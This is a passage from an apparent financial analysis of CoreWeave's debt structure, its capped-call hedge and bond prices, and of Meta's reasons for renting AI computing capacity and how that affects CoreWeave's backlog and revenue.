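To limit the dilution, CoreWeave bought a capped call, a hedge sold by banks. If the share price ends above $119.60, the banks owe CoreWeave the difference on all the shares underlying the notes, up to a share price of $230. At $150, holders could claim about $5.0 billion on their $4 billion of notes. CoreWeave could repay the $4 billion in cash and cover the rest with the banks' $1.0 billion, without diluting existing shareholders. If it paid entirely in stock, the hedge would offset only about 6.8 million of the 33.4 million new shares. At $250, the hedge would leave about $670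 million of holders' gains uncovered.

CoreWeave budgeted $430.5 million for the hedge on the first $3.5 billion of notes, which works out to about $490 million for the full $4 billion at the same rate. After the hedge and the banks' commissions, CoreWeave had about $3.45 billion left to spend. If the shares never reach $119.60, the hedge will pay nothing and CoreWeave will still have to repay $4 billion. Its borrowing cost would then be about 4.2% a year instead of 1.75%, which is still less than half the rate on the senior notes.

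Holders would gain from converting only if the shares rose about 150% from their December 4 price. Until they convert, the bond pays $17.50 a year per $1,000. It ranks equally with the senior notes and is due to be repaid in full in October 2032. At the 18% yield investors wanted on the senior notes in late November, a bond with those payments and no conversion right would be worth only about 43 cents on the dollar. The right to convert adds some value because a volatile share price can change a lot in six years.

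### Who gets paid first

The noteholders' main weakness is structural subordination. They lent to the parent company, but much of CoreWeave's equipment and many of its customer contracts belong to SPVs, which must pay their own lenders before passing money up to the parent. The notes are "senior" only in that no other debt of the parent is contractually ahead of them. Some of CoreWeave's subsidiaries guarantee the notes, but presumably not the SPVs, which have pledged nearly everything they own to the contract lenders.

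Suppose an SPV owes its lenders $4 billion when CoreWeave fails. The amount left for noteholders depends on what the SPV's contract and machines are worth.

| Value of the SPV's assets | Paid to the SPV's lenders | Left for the parent's creditors | Lenders' loss before any guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $4 billion | $1 billion | None |
| $4 billion | $4 billion | Nothing | None |
| $3 billion | $3 billion | Nothing | $1 billion |

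The last case is worse for noteholders if the parent has guaranteed the loan. The SPV's lenders can then claim their unpaid $1 billion from the parent, which leaves less of the parent's other assets for noteholders. CoreWeave has guaranteed most of its contract loans at least in part, but it has not guaranteed DDTL 4.0, and it describes the December loan as non-recourse too. Noteholders are therefore better protected from losses on the Meta loans than on most of the others, though they are still the last to be paid from Meta's fees.

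While CoreWeave is healthy, noteholders depend on the surplus that its SPVs pass to the parent company. In the earlier example, Meta's fees left about $400 million a year after DDTL 4.0's debt payments. That would cover the $338 million of yearly interest on the April senior and convertible notes, but only about half the interest on all the notes CoreWeave sold in 2026. Other contracts also produce surpluses, but the parent has other bills to pay from them.

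The surplus can also shrink quickly when a customer scales back its contract. Cape Fear Advisors found a clause in one of the older loans, DDTL 2.1, that generally keeps repayments at their original level even if a customer negotiates a smaller or shorter contract. If that change cut the customer's yearly fees by $50 million, the money available to the parent would fall by as much as $50 million. DDTL 2.1 isn't known to finance any Meta order, but the clause shows how a loss on one contract can hurt noteholders before it hurts the lenders.

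Noteholders will also be repaid later than many other creditors. At the end of September, CoreWeave had $11.0 billion of principal due in 2027, up from $6.2 billion three months earlier. The senior notes come due in October 2031, about six months before the final deadline on DDTL 4.0 and more than a year before the December loan ends. CoreWeave will have to repay or refinance the notes while its lenders still have first claim on some of Meta's fees.

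### The fall in the notes' price

The senior notes lost about a quarter of their face value in seven months.

| Date in 2026 | Price per dollar of face value | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| April 9 | 100 cents | 9.75% |
| Mid-April | 102 cents | about 9.3% |
| October 20 | 79.25 cents | about 16% |
| November 25 | about 74 cents | 17.9% |

The yield rises when the price falls because the payments stay the same. An investor who bought a $1,000 note for $740 would still receive $97.50 a year, or 13% of the purchase price, and gain $260 at maturity. The interest and the gain together produce the yield of about 18%.

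This shows roughly what investors would demand on new notes, but it doesn't change what CoreWeave pays on the notes it has already sold.

The October fall was part of a wider loss of confidence in neoclouds. Burns (2026) reported in *CoreWeave Debt Tumbles Anew as Korean Neocloud IPO Tanks* that AI-related securities sold off around the world on October 7. On October 20, shares in Elice Group, a South Korean neocloud, fell by more than 32% on their first day of trading. CoreWeave's notes had briefly recovered to 83 cents the day before, after Goldman Sachs upgraded the company's shares, but the Elice news sent them to a new low. Elice has no obvious connection to CoreWeave's contracts, so the fall in the notes probably reflected investors' fears about the whole industry more than any news about Meta.

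CoreWeave's bonds regained some of their losses in early December. The $1.25 billion of dollar notes sold in June traded at 79.25 cents on December 3, after falling as low as 71.75 cents the week before, according to 金融界. The April notes have the same ranking and a similar interest rate, so they probably recovered too. The cost of insuring against a CoreWeave default fell by more than two percentage points that week but was still more than twice its June level. The recovery may not have lasted, since CoreWeave's shares dropped 12% the next day.

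Investors will earn the promised 18% yield only if CoreWeave makes every payment. But a buyer at $740 wouldn't necessarily lose money in a default. If CoreWeave paid interest for three and a half years and then failed, the buyer would have collected about $341. Recovering $400 of the note's face value would bring the total to $741, enough to break even, ignoring the time value of money.

### The price of the two kinds of credit

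The December loan shows how much CoreWeave saves by borrowing against Meta's contract. At 7.25%, the middle of the early yield range, the yearly difference from an 18% yield on $4.35 billion would be:

$4.35 billion × (18% − 7.25%) = about $468 million

The same calculation using spring rates gives a much smaller figure, about $167 million a year on $4.35 billion. The fixed-rate part of DDTL 4.0 cost about 5.9% in March, and the senior notes cost 9.75% in April. Since then, the cost of CoreWeave's unsecured credit has risen much faster than the cost of borrowing against Meta's contracts.

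The $468 million is the difference in the first year if CoreWeave borrows the whole amount at once, and it would shrink as CoreWeave repays the loan. The gap could also be wider than 10.75 percentage points, because investors were pricing existing notes and might have wanted more than 18% to buy another $4.35 billion.

Part of the saving also comes at the noteholders' expense. The lenders have first claim on the contract and the chips, which leaves less for the parent's other creditors in a default. If CoreWeave pledges its best contracts this way, its unsecured debt becomes riskier and new unsecured borrowing costs more. Noteholders can still gain overall if the project earns more than the loan costs.

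### A strong contract or a weak remainder

On October 22, Burns found DDTL 4.0 quoted at 98.5 to 99.5 cents on the dollar, just after the senior notes had fallen to 79.25. DDTL 5.0, whose main customers are rated junk, was quoted at 99 to 99.5. Lenders apparently still expected the contracts to repay their loans, even when the customer was less creditworthy than Meta. Part of the price gap between the loans and the notes exists because investors get their money back gradually on a contract loan but only at maturity on a note.

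Goldman Sachs's analysts argued that the market was overestimating CoreWeave's future borrowing costs and underestimating what its computing equipment would earn. If they are right, revenue from the contracts will pay off the loans against them, and the parent will receive the surplus and keep chips it can still rent out. CoreWeave already repaid $2.9 billion on its older contract loans in the first nine months of 2026, and each repayment reduces the debt that ranks ahead of the noteholders on those assets.

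George Schultze, whose firm invests in companies in financial trouble, told Burns that CoreWeave was "Exhibit One" for overleveraged balance sheets. He expected it to need more money from shareholders because bond investors won't fund a business plan forever. Schultze admitted he was no expert on neoclouds, but his argument was about the amount of debt and didn't depend on the contracts being bad.

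Both views could be right. A loan price near 100 cents means lenders expect a contract to cover its loan, but it doesn't show how much will be left for the parent. Rapid growth makes the remainder smaller for a while, because CoreWeave has to pay its share of each new project before it earns anything from that project. If it put $300 million into each of ten projects and each returned $100 million a year, it would spend $3 billion before getting the first $1 billion back. The parent could run short of cash even if every project were profitable. The low price of the notes is therefore better evidence of doubts about CoreWeave's finances than about Meta's contract.

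CoreWeave could ease the pressure by growing more slowly, but it has already promised much of the capacity to customers.

### CoreWeave stops selling unsecured debt

On November 10, finance chief Nitin Agrawal told analysts that CoreWeave did not plan to issue more unsecured debt at the parent through 2027 "at current yields". Michael Intrator said the company didn't need to. CoreWeave could still issue more if yields fall. According to Dina, Agrawal also projected less than $5 billion of new parent-level debt through 2027, which could include secured borrowing or new notes at lower yields.

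CoreWeave plans to rely mainly on contract loans, supplier credit, its own cash flow and advance payments from customers. It expected to collect about $9 billion in prepayments and deposits over the following three months, while it had raised an average of about $4.8 billion a quarter from notes and convertibles earlier in the year. CoreWeave doesn't pay customers an 18% yield on this money, but it owes them computing in return and will collect less cash from them later.

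Selling shares is another way to replace the notes. Luke Yang of Morningstar told Burns that CoreWeave had borrowed heavily because debt used to be cheaper than equity. With yields so high, he thought shares or convertibles were the natural choice.

On December 7, CoreWeave announced a $3 billion sale of shares and warrants to Jane Street. For each $60, Jane Street gets one share, or a right equivalent to one, plus a warrant to buy another share for $95 until December 2031. CoreWeave described the price as a 25% premium to the last closing price of $47.94. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *CoreWeave, Who Borrowed, and Who Pays*, valued the warrant at about $18 to $32, which means Jane Street pays about $28 to $42 for the share itself, less than the closing price.

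The December sale creates 50 million shares or their equivalent, and the warrants could add another 50 million. In April, CoreWeave raised $4 billion from convertible notes that could create at most about 33 million shares under their initial terms. The December sale dilutes existing shareholders more, but CoreWeave never has to repay the money, and shareholders rank behind noteholders if the company fails.

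## Why Meta rents capacity while building its own data centers

Meta is building some of the largest data centers in the world, could buy the same Nvidia racks itself, and can borrow more cheaply than CoreWeave. Renting means paying for CoreWeave's profit as well, so Meta must expect something in return, such as faster delivery or an easier exit.

### Meta's own spending

Meta's capital expenditure was about $72 billion in 2025. When CoreWeave announced the April deal, Meta was forecasting $115 billion to $135 billion for 2026 (Meta, 2026). It has raised that forecast three times since.

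| Forecast made in | Meta's capital expenditure for 2026 |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | $115–135 billion |
| April 2026 | $125–145 billion |
| July 2026 | $130–145 billion |
| October 2026 | $135–145 billion |

Meta (2026) attributed the April increase mainly to higher component prices, but also to data center costs for capacity it would need in later years. So part of the extra $10 billion pays for the same equipment at a higher price.

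Most of Meta's spending comes late in the year. The company spent $50.9 billion in the first half (Roytburg, 2026, *Meta stock drops 10% as free cash flow gets crushed*) and $34.9 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, 2026, *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*). It would have to spend about $49 billion in the fourth quarter to reach the bottom of its forecast and about $59 billion to reach the top.

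Meta is spending more cash than its business produces. Free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, fell to $784 million in the second quarter and to minus $2.1 billion in the third. If operations bring in about $33 billion again in the fourth quarter, Meta will be short by $16 billion to $26 billion. It had about $82 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it can cover the gap for a while. It is also preparing other sources of money. Eastmoney's *Meta预计2026年资本开支最高1450亿美元* (2026) listed investment-grade debt, partnerships and new equity alongside operating cash flow.

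Meta has no public forecast for 2027. Its finance chief, Susan Li, declined to give one in July, and the company was still preparing its budget in October, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). Existing contracts are a partial guide. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* reports that, at the end of June, Meta had $81.65 billion in non-cancelable commitments due in 2027. Some of this amount is rent for cloud computing, which doesn't count as capital expenditure, and Meta will also buy things in 2027 that it hadn't ordered by June.

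### What the computing is for

In October 2026, Meta released Muse Wonder, part of its newest family of AI models, Muse. Meta describes it as its first frontier model. In November, the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 points on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Meta was still well behind the leaders, although that score doesn't cover Muse Wonder Full, the stronger version of the model.

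More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up a Muse personal agent in the product's first month and a half, and about a quarter of them, roughly 2.5 million, used one on a given day. That is far fewer than the billions who use Meta's apps daily, but an agent that works on a task for an hour can use far more computing than a person scrolling through posts.

Meta has also begun using Muse models to identify what posts, videos and advertisements contain. Li said that in offline tests the models did this better than the older systems and cost over 80% less per item, EconoTimes reported. Meta could therefore process five times as much material for the same money, or the same amount with far fewer machines. Its spending plans suggest it expects to use its machines for more work.

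The stated purpose of Meta's April order from CoreWeave is inference, or running trained AI models, but Meta hasn't said which products will run on CoreWeave's machines. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of Meta's $64.6 billion in third-quarter revenue, and Meta hasn't reported separate revenue from Muse.

### Louisiana, Ohio and Texas

Three of Meta's building projects are each designed for a gigawatt (1,000 MW) or more. The April deal probably covers 200 to 350 MW.

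| Site | Planned power | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|
| Prometheus, New Albany, Ohio | about 1 gigawatt | 2026 |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | more than 2 gigawatts, later up to 5 | in stages, with 2 gigawatts by 2030 |
| El Paso, Texas | about 1 gigawatt | 2028 |

Meta put some of its servers at Prometheus in large tent-like structures because ordinary buildings would have taken longer to build. In 2026, it raised its announced investment in El Paso from $1.5 billion to $10 billion.

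In October 2025 Meta formed a venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build its Louisiana campus for about $27 billion. Funds managed by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The $27 billion covers the buildings and long-lived equipment for power, cooling and connections, but Meta has to pay for the chips separately. The venture's money came largely from bonds that mature in 2049 and yield about 6.6%. CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan in March 2026 had a lower fixed rate of 5.9%, but the comparison isn't exact, because investors usually want a higher rate for lending over 24 years than over six.

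Meta will rent the finished campus from the venture. The first leases last only four years, with options to extend. Investors in a $27 billion campus would normally want a much longer commitment, so Meta also guaranteed part of the site's value for the first 16 years of operation. If Meta leaves and the campus is worth less than the guaranteed value, Meta has to pay the venture the difference, up to a cap. For example, if the guaranteed value were $20 billion and the campus were worth $14 billion, Meta would owe $6 billion, or the cap if that was lower.

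Meta can therefore leave after four years, but leaving may be expensive, especially when demand for data centers is weak, which is when Meta would have the most reason to leave. By contrast, Meta can't end its CoreWeave orders early without cause, but it owes nothing for the building or the chips after the orders end in 2032.

### Meta's other rental deals

CoreWeave is one of several suppliers. These are the largest known deals of this kind:

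| Supplier | Date | Size | Status of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | August 2025 | More than $10 billion over six years | News reports |
| CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion, through 2031 | Securities filing |
| Oracle | Late 2025 | About $20 billion | News reports of talks |
| Nebius | November 2025 | About $3 billion over five years | Announced by Nebius |
| Nebius | March 2026 | $12 billion, plus up to $15 billion | Announced by Nebius |
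| CoreWeave | April 2026 | About $21 billion, through 2032 | Securities filing |
| Crusoe | June 2026 | About 1.6 gigawatts | Power only, no price |

Oracle named Meta as a new cloud capacity customer in December 2025, so those talks evidently led to a contract, but Oracle didn't disclose its size. Crusoe develops data centers and also runs its own AI cloud. Its 1.6 gigawatts is about five to eight times the power estimated for CoreWeave's April deal. But power alone is a poor guide to cost, because a building without chips is far cheaper to rent than one full of them.

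Under the second part of the large Nebius deal, Nebius will try to sell the capacity to other customers, and Meta has promised to buy what is left. Meta's *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its first-quarter accounts, describes an obligation to buy up to $14.72 billion of cloud capacity over five years, which is almost certainly this promise. Nvidia made a similar promise to CoreWeave in 2025.

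Meta may have to buy most of this capacity when it is least useful. If demand is strong, Nebius will sell to others and Meta will get little. In a slump, Nebius will have plenty left over, and Meta may already have idle machines of its own.

### CoreWeave's share of the total

Meta's non-cancelable commitments rose from $237.67 billion at the end of March to $349.31 billion at the end of June. They are mostly for outside cloud capacity and for equipment, but Meta doesn't give a separate figure for cloud capacity. Leases it had signed that hadn't yet begun, mainly for data centers, also grew over those three months, from about $183 billion to about $279 billion, and Meta added another $68 billion in July.

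| Measure, as of June 30, 2026 | Meta's total | CoreWeave's part | CoreWeave's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-cancelable commitments | $349 billion | up to $35.2 billion | up to about 10% |
| Commitments plus leases not yet begun | $628 billion | up to $35.2 billion | up to about 6% |
| Commitments due in 2027 | $82 billion | up to about $6 billion | up to about 7% |

The shares are upper limits because Meta had probably paid for some of the first order by then and payments for the second order will start slowly. The first and third rows, but not the second, also depend on Meta counting its CoreWeave orders as commitments rather than leases.

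Meta disclosed that infrastructure contracts it signed in April increased its commitments by about $24 billion. That increase may not include all of the $21 billion CoreWeave deal, because the order form for the new capacity is dated March 31. Meta may have counted that capacity in its March total and only the option in April.

These figures make CoreWeave an important but replaceable supplier to Meta. CoreWeave is the more dependent of the two, since Meta's $35 billion made up about a quarter of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog at the end of September, before subtracting what Meta had already paid.

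### Speed and power

Meta started work on its El Paso data center in October 2025 and plans to open it in 2028. When it signed the CoreWeave order in March 2026, it expected to get capacity from 2027. If Meta had started another data center that month and it took as long as El Paso, it would have opened in 2028 or 2029.

CoreWeave had already leased sites and arranged power before Meta asked, and Meta is paying for earlier access to those sites. That head start is CoreWeave's advantage, since it doesn't build faster than everyone else. The tents in Ohio show that Meta can also build quickly when it has land and power, so it is probably renting because it is short of sites that are ready for equipment.

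Meta added nearly $100 billion of future leases in three months, which it wouldn't have done if it had enough sites of its own. CoreWeave's capacity is a small addition to those leases.

Delays would reduce the time Meta saves by renting, and CoreWeave has delivered late before. If the capacity arrives a year late, Meta will have saved little time compared with building its own.

### Early access to new chips

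The April order includes some of the first Vera Rubin systems. This could be a good reason for a small AI company to rent, because Nvidia can't supply everyone at once and CoreWeave gets new systems early.

Access to Nvidia's chips is a weaker reason for Meta to rent capacity, because Meta can get them without CoreWeave. Meta is one of Nvidia's largest customers, and in February 2026 Nvidia announced a multiyear agreement under which Meta would install millions of Nvidia GPUs, including Rubin models.

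CoreWeave may still save Meta some work, because the first racks of a new design usually have faults that engineers have to find, and CoreWeave has already started looking for them. Meta can also compare CoreWeave's way of running the racks with its own. These benefits alone seem too small to justify a $21 billion order.

### A shorter commitment

A data center can last for decades, and Meta's leases run for as long as 30 years, but its CoreWeave orders end after about six. If Meta needs less computing for AI in 2033 than it now expects, or needs it somewhere else, CoreWeave will have to find another customer for the data center.

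CoreWeave's lease on the building could have up to nine years left by then. Meta avoids most of this risk, though CoreWeave presumably charges something for taking it.

The orders give Meta much less flexibility over chips. For accounting purposes, Meta assumes that its servers last about five and a half years, so a six-year order lasts about as long as a GPU's useful life. If a much better chip comes out in 2029, Meta will still have to pay CoreWeave for the old ones until 2032. If Meta owned them, it could sell them or rent them out, but it can't do that with CoreWeave's machines unless CoreWeave agrees.

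### How renting looks in the accounts

Meta counts the servers it buys as capital expenditure and the rent for CoreWeave's servers as an expense each year. It expected infrastructure costs, which include outside cloud spending, to account for most of the growth in its expenses in 2026.

Equipping 200 to 350 MW would cost roughly $8 billion to $13 billion at CoreWeave's overall spending rate of about $38 million per megawatt. Renting keeps that cost out of Meta's capital expenditure in 2026 and 2027 and replaces it with fees of about $3.5 billion a year. Meta would save less in the first year or two if it paid part of the fees in advance.

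Arkolith pointed out that investors who look only at capital expenditure will miss this kind of spending. BTW Media explained that a signed lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until the building is ready for the tenant to use, when it becomes a liability on the balance sheet.

Meta probably didn't rent from CoreWeave mainly to make its accounts look better. An extra $8 billion to $13 billion over two years would have made little difference to a budget of about $140 billion a year. Meta also had more cash when it signed than in the third quarter, when free cash flow was negative and postponing a payment of that size had become more valuable. Its operating cash flow for the first nine months was $97 billion, which implies free cash flow of about $12 billion in the first quarter.

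Even Meta can't always rely on its credit alone with suppliers. At the end of March, it had to keep $5 billion of its cash in restricted funds under a multiyear purchase agreement with a company it didn't name.

### What renting costs

Meta's own contract lets CoreWeave borrow cheaply, so CoreWeave's otherwise high borrowing costs are a weaker argument against renting from it than they seem. Suppose the equipment costs $10 billion and the owner pays for it in equal installments over five years. CoreWeave borrows 90% of the money against Meta's contract and raises the other 10% at the rate on its ordinary bonds.

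| | Meta's rate | CoreWeave's average rate | Extra cost of CoreWeave's financing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2026 | 5% (assumed) | 6.3% | about $80 million a year |
| Late 2026 | 5.85% | 8.3% | about $160 million a year |

The extra cost is 2% to 5% of Meta's $3.5 billion a year. If CoreWeave had to finance everything at 18%, its bond yield in late November, the financing would cost over $800 million more a year than Meta's own borrowing, and renting would make little sense.

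CoreWeave's profit is probably a larger cost to Meta. In the earlier example of the $8.5 billion loan, CoreWeave's surplus over five years exceeded the money it had put in by about $1.1 billion. If the chips were still worth 10% of their $9.4 billion cost at the end, its gain would be around $2 billion, about a tenth of the $19 billion that Meta paid. The example uses a cautious ratio from a rating agency, so the real profit could be higher.

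Meta might not save all of that by building its own data centers. It would need to hire more staff and find sites, and some of those sites would open late. But at its scale, Meta may be able to run data centers more cheaply than CoreWeave.

Renting early has also turned out well on price so far. If CoreWeave's price increases in the summer of 2026 applied to contracts like Meta's, the capacity Meta gets for $3.5 billion a year would have cost a new customer about $4.8 billion a year by the autumn. Meta couldn't have known in March that prices would rise this way, and they could fall well below its contract price before 2032.

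Dependence on a financially weak supplier is a more serious risk. If CoreWeave ran out of money, Meta could lose working machines when replacements were scarce, along with any fees it had prepaid. Using several suppliers limits that damage, but Nebius, Crusoe and CoreWeave all depend on similar investors and much the same equipment, so they could get into trouble at the same time.

### Too little capacity or too much

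CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, thinks that companies such as Meta will keep building their own data centers and renting capacity because there is "too much risk not to". He has an obvious interest in this view, since his company rents out that capacity, but Meta's executives reason in a similar way.

Li said in July that she expected Meta's profitable uses for computing to keep exceeding its capacity, Roytburg reported. That is Meta's main explanation for its spending, and its core business provides some evidence for it. On its October 2025 earnings call, Meta (2025) credited better recommendation systems with increasing the time people spent on Facebook by 5% and on Threads, its text-based network, by 10%. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg also treated overbuilding as a manageable risk on that call, because Meta could slow construction and grow into the extra capacity.

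Meta's revenue makes the gamble easier to accept. At the third quarter's rate, Meta takes in about $258 billion a year, so the $3.5 billion for CoreWeave is about 1.4% of revenue. If the extra computing improved advertising enough to raise revenue by 2%, or about $5 billion, it would more than pay for itself. If the machines sat idle, the loss would hurt but wouldn't endanger the company.

The same reasoning is much less reassuring when Meta applies it to every project at once. At the end of June it had $628 billion in commitments and future leases, about two and a half years of revenue. Idle capacity on that scale would be a serious problem, and rented capacity would be hard to cut because the contracts are take-or-pay. Meta can delay a building it hasn't started, but it would still have to pay for a CoreWeave cluster that is ready on time.

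Meta has other large bills. In August 2026, it agreed to pay states about $18 billion over ten years to settle claims about young people's safety, though the payments partly depend on what TikTok and YouTube do. In October, a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a privacy case, and the company plans to appeal. Gerut reported that Meta would move money from its virtual reality business to AI and create a new class of stock to help pay for its plans.

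### Meta's plan to sell computing

On July 1, 2026, Bloomberg reported that Meta was building a cloud business to sell excess AI capacity. *Meta wants to rent out its spare AI compute* (Stanciuc, 2026) described two forms the business might take. Meta could sell access to AI models running on its own machines, as Amazon does through its Bedrock service, or rent out the machines themselves, as CoreWeave does. The work was reportedly under Meta Compute, a unit led by infrastructure chief Santosh Janardhan, Daniel Gross from Meta's AI group and company president Dina Powell McCormick.

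Meta's shares rose more than 10% that day, while CoreWeave's fell 10.8% (The News International, *Meta to launch Cloud business to monetize excess AI computing power*, 2026). On July 9, Zuckerberg confirmed that Meta was exploring the idea and said it "makes sense" (Dina, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). On July 29, he confirmed that Meta planned to enter the cloud business and promised an update soon.

Zuckerberg said companies were offering Meta much more for its computing capacity than Meta had paid. But he thought it would be "foolish" to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because he expected a higher margin from "selling intelligence", meaning AI services that run on that capacity.

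Meta has since released Muse agents and Muse Wonder, which fit that preference, and has discussed earning money from subscriptions, business services and transaction fees. By early December, there was no public sign that it had begun renting out raw computing capacity on a large scale.

Meta probably had not bought more computing capacity than it needed in the near term, although the first reports used the word "excess." It signed the Crusoe deal in June and $68 billion of data center leases in July, which would be strange if its machines were sitting idle. But most of that capacity will arrive in 2027 or later, so Meta could be short of computing now and still have too much then.

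Meta can also sensibly sell capacity while it has a shortage. Suppose its best use of a GPU earns $5 an hour, its least valuable use earns $2, and outsiders will pay $3. Meta should keep GPUs for the $5 use and rent out those that would otherwise go to the $2 use. Li's statement that Meta has plenty of profitable uses is compatible with selling some GPU hours, as long as outsiders pay more than the least profitable use earns.

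Morningstar's *Meta earnings* presented selling computing capacity to other companies as a second way to make money from the same investment, alongside better advertising. Such sales make overbuilding less risky if only Meta has too much capacity. If the whole industry has too much, the price of computing will fall just when Meta wants to sell. The plan is therefore best seen as a possible new business that also gives Meta limited protection against overbuilding.

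Meta has never run a cloud business and would have to learn how. It would need a sales force, customer support and software that keeps each customer's data separate. Selling large blocks of capacity to a few AI companies would be easier than competing with Amazon for thousands of ordinary customers. CoreWeave makes most of its money from such large deals.

Even a modest share of Meta's capacity would matter to CoreWeave. A tenth of the planned 5 gigawatts in Louisiana would be 500 megawatts, nearly 30% of what CoreWeave had switched on at the end of September 2026. CoreWeave does have experience serving a competitor, since Microsoft was its largest customer in 2025.

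Meta's existing orders give it no right to leave if it starts competing with CoreWeave. CoreWeave faces more risk when the orders expire in 2032. By then Meta may have several gigawatts of its own capacity and a business selling the surplus, and CoreWeave may be looking for new customers for the machines Meta no longer needs.

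## What the deal does to CoreWeave's revenue, costs and debt

Meta's April 2026 order added about $21 billion to CoreWeave's contracted revenue, but the fees reportedly don't begin until 2027. CoreWeave's accounts for 2026 therefore include the cost of preparing for the order and almost none of the income from it.

### How the backlog grew

CoreWeave's revenue backlog more than doubled in a year, from the $55.6 billion it reported for the end of September 2025 (Business Wire, 2025). CoreWeave doesn't publish quarterly figures for new commitments, so the last column is an estimate, calculated as the change in the backlog plus the quarter's revenue. Revenue is added back because it leaves the backlog once CoreWeave earns it.

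| End of | Backlog | Change | Estimated new commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $55.6 billion | | |
| December 2025 | $66.8 billion | +$11.2 billion | about $13 billion |
| March 2026 | $99.4 billion | +$32.6 billion | about $35 billion |
| June 2026 | about $104 billion | about +$5 billion | about $7 billion |
| September 2026 | $132.5 billion | about +$28 billion | about $32 billion |

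Meta signed the order form for its new capacity on March 31, the last day of the first quarter. If CoreWeave counted the whole $21 billion that day, the deal made up about 60% of the quarter's new commitments, and the backlog would have been about $78 billion without it.

CoreWeave hasn't said whether it counted the option part of the deal in March or in April. It was probably March, because new commitments in the second quarter came to only about $7 billion, and Jane Street's April order was worth about $6 billion. The remaining $1 billion or so is less than the Meta option, which was worth several billion, though a cut to another customer's order could have offset the option in the total.

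The jump in the third quarter had other causes. CoreWeave said it added more than $25 billion of commitments in the first weeks of that quarter, and none of the known Meta orders date from then.

Almost all of the March backlog, $98.8 billion, consisted of remaining performance obligations. According to CoreWeave's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter, the company reduces these by its estimates of credits it may owe for poor service, revenue it may never earn because of late delivery, and capacity it has the right to resell. Meta's order may therefore have added somewhat less than its headline value to the backlog.

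The obligations grew by $38.1 billion in the first quarter, $5.5 billion more than the backlog did. At the end of 2025, the backlog included about $6 billion that CoreWeave estimated it would earn, and by March that part had shrunk to $0.6 billion. Some of this estimated business seems to have become firm commitments, so the growth in obligations overstates how much new business CoreWeave won.

CoreWeave expected to earn 36% of the March obligations (about $35.6 billion) by March 2028, another 39% (about $38.5 billion) in the following two years and the rest (about $24.7 billion) in the three years after that. If Meta pays evenly, its two orders would bring in about $13.6 billion after March 2030, more than half of that $24.7 billion. The April order therefore matters most at the end of the schedule, when many of CoreWeave's older contracts will have expired.

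### A few very large customers

CoreWeave's 10-Q identifies its largest customers only by letter, so it doesn't show which of them, if any, is Meta. Customer A supplied 45% of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, down from 72% a year earlier, and Customer B supplied 20%. No other customer reached 10%. Microsoft supplied about two-thirds of revenue in 2025.

Customer A's share of CoreWeave's revenue fell because CoreWeave's total revenue grew faster than its revenue from A, which rose from about $707 million to $935 million.

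The same filing lists Customer C because it owed CoreWeave about $466 million at the end of March, 22% of all unpaid bills. C supplied less than 10% of the quarter's revenue, or under $208 million, so CoreWeave had probably billed it in advance.

Announced contract values give a rough picture of the backlog. LongYield (2026) put OpenAI's commitments at up to about $22.4 billion. The table compares the original values of known contracts with the backlog at the end of September 2026.

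| Customer | Announced value | Share of $132.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | up to $35.2 billion | up to 27% |
| OpenAI | up to $22.4 billion | up to 17% |
| Nvidia | $6.3 billion | up to 5% |
| Jane Street | about $6 billion | up to 5% |
| All others, including Microsoft | at least about $63 billion | at least 47% |

These shares are upper limits for the named customers because CoreWeave has already earned some of the money and may not count every contract in full. In the fall of 2025, OpenAI's full $22.4 billion would have been 40% of the backlog, but no customer made up more than 35%, so CoreWeave had probably left part of that amount out.

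Signing more customers does little to reduce CoreWeave's dependence on a few of them, because the largest orders are so big. A hundred new customers with $50 million contracts would add $5 billion, less than a quarter of Meta's April order. In *What CoreWeave's $1.3 Billion deferred revenue reclassification might be telling us*, Usvyatsky and McKenna (2026) acknowledged that Meta and OpenAI had made CoreWeave less dependent on Microsoft, but they thought the underlying risk remained because billions of dollars still depended on a handful of contracts with performance conditions.

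Alpha Spread (2025) reported that customers with investment-grade credit made up more than 60% of CoreWeave's backlog in the fall of 2025. Meta's April order made the backlog more creditworthy but left CoreWeave exposed to Meta's decisions in 2032. CoreWeave's large customers are all betting on AI, so if demand for AI disappointed, several of them might want smaller contracts in the same year.

### Prepaid money and cancellable contracts

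CoreWeave records prepaid fees as deferred revenue, a liability, because it still owes the service. If a customer prepays $120 million for a year of service, the deferred revenue from that payment falls by $10 million a month.

CoreWeave had $8.2 billion of deferred revenue at the end of 2025 and $7.5 billion at the end of March 2026. During those three months it moved $1.3 billion to a separate account called "customer liabilities" and recognized $304 million of the opening balance as revenue. The balance fell by only about $0.7 billion, so CoreWeave must also have billed customers about $0.9 billion in advance.

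The $1.3 billion was still a liability after the move, but possibly of a different kind. Usvyatsky and McKenna found that, under accounting guidance, if a customer prepays for a period it can cancel without penalty, the company must treat the payment as money it may need to refund, not as deferred revenue. If the right to cancel later lapses, the money can become deferred revenue again.

CoreWeave didn't explain which contracts were involved or what had changed. By the end of June, the customer liabilities account had disappeared from the notes to its accounts, though CoreWeave has not disclosed any refund. Deferred revenue had risen to $9.7 billion, according to *Deferred Revenue, Explained* (Sean, 2026). The $2.2 billion increase is large enough to include the $1.3 billion returning to deferred revenue, which would happen if a right to cancel had lapsed, but it could also consist entirely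 of new prepayments.

In the third quarter, CoreWeave moved another $1.9 billion out of deferred revenue, this time "as contracts became cancellable". The customers had not canceled these contracts and may intend to keep them. One reason could be a late data center, since CoreWeave's contracts can let a customer leave after a long enough delay. A contract could also include a planned date on which the customer may leave. The filings don't identify the customers, so nothing connects either amount to Meta.

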